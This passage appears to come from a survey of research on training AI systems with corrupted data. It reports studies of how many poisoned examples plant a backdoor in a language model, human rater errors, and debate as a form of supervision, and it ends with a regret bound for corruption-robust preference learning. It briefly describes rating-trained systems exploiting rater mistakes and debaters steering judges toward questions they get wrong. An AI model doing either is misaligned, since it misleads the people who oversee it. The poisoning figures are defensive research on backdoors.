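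- *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. A larger clean dataset gave no protection against a fixed number.
- In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the size of the clean dataset did matter. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the effect persisted at every size tested, up to 400,000 clean examples.
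- *Pick Your Poison* (2026) held the number fixed and changed only which examples were poisoned. The success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

No single number of corrupted examples is safe, because the threshold depends on the behaviour, the model and the stage of training. Tests with randomly chosen examples can greatly underestimate what an adversary could do.

Voting is again impractical, because withstanding 250 poisoned documents would take more than 500 language models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the text.

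### Errors by human supervisors

Errors can concentrate on particular inputs even without an attacker. Developers train many AI systems on human judgements, often by asking people which of two outputs they prefer. Whether these people's mistakes resemble label noise is disputed, and the answer determines which guarantees apply.

Many mistakes, such as slips and choices between outputs of nearly equal quality, look like noise. In Paleka and Sanyal's image experiments, human mistakes were less harmful than uniform noise. Collecting several judgements reduces such mistakes. If each of nine raters independently has a 20% chance of error on a question, their majority is wrong 2% of the time.

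Other mistakes depend on the content being rated. If a confident but false answer misleads 60% of raters, the majority of nine is wrong 73% of the time, and adding raters makes it worse. Such mistakes are closer to agnostic noise. Training can also aggravate them, because a system trained to get high ratings is rewarded for producing whatever its raters overrate. Ni and Lai (2026) likewise warn in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* that optimisation may reinforce an error in the inferred reward.

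As noted at the start, a worst-case bound covers both kinds of mistake if supervisors are wrong on at most an ε share of questions. But that share depends on which questions are counted. In debate, a proposed form of supervision, two AI systems argue about a claim and a person judges some of the questions that come up. Judges may be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions. But if a debater wins more often by raising the questions judges get wrong, those may become half of the questions judges see, and the error rate rises to 50%.

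Supervisors can record which questions the trained systems raise, but they need trusted answers to measure the error rate on those questions. A debate can also allow for errors directly, by letting the opposing system overwrite the judge's answers to up to an ε share of questions. A claim then wins only if some argument for it holds up under every such change. This resembles protection against targeted corruption and has a similar drawback. If a true claim depends on a few particular questions, the opponent can defeat it by overwriting the answers to them.

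Even a correct value of ε doesn't determine what happens in the cases a guarantee leaves out. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute notes that some proposed debate methods guarantee honesty in a 1 − ε fraction of cases, and asks how to restrict what systems can do in the rest. It is particularly concerned with settings where a single error could cause large-scale harm, which it calls high-stakes, citing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A system that makes 100,000 decisions a day with an error rate of 0.01% still makes about ten mistakes a day. The institute also asks for bounds that connect an adversary's influence to the severity of the failure, which in a hospital could range from a typing error in a discharge note to a hundredfold overdose.

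Ni and Lai prove a bound that takes severity into account. A learner acts in K episodes, and after each one a person compares what it did with a fixed reference. The adversary sees each answer and may flip up to C of them in total. The learner tries to maximise its average reward over the worst α share of outcomes, where α = 1 gives the ordinary average. Its regret, the total shortfall relative to the best possible policy, is at most of order

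(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα),

up to logarithms and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ measures how strongly the comparisons respond to differences in reward.

The second term is the penalty for corruption. At α = 5% it is 20 times as large as for the ordinary average, because errors about the worst 5% of outcomes count 20 times as much. The first term, which remains even without corruption, grows only by a factor of about 4.5. If a fraction ε of the answers is flipped, then C = εK, and the penalty per episode is dε/(κα), which does not shrink with more data. With d = 10, κ = 0.25 and α = 5%, it equals 800ε. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the shortfall in an episode cannot exceed 2, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.25%. For the ordinary average, the limit is 5%.

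The learner achieves this bound by giving less weight to comparisons that its current estimate is uncertain about, because a flipped answer would do the most damage there. It fixes each weight before seeing the answer. In experiments with four kinds of attack, this weighting consistently reduced regret. The theorem assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the learner knows an upper bound on C. Both assumptions are hard to check for human judgements of language model outputs, because nobody has a list of the relevant features or a count of the mistakes.
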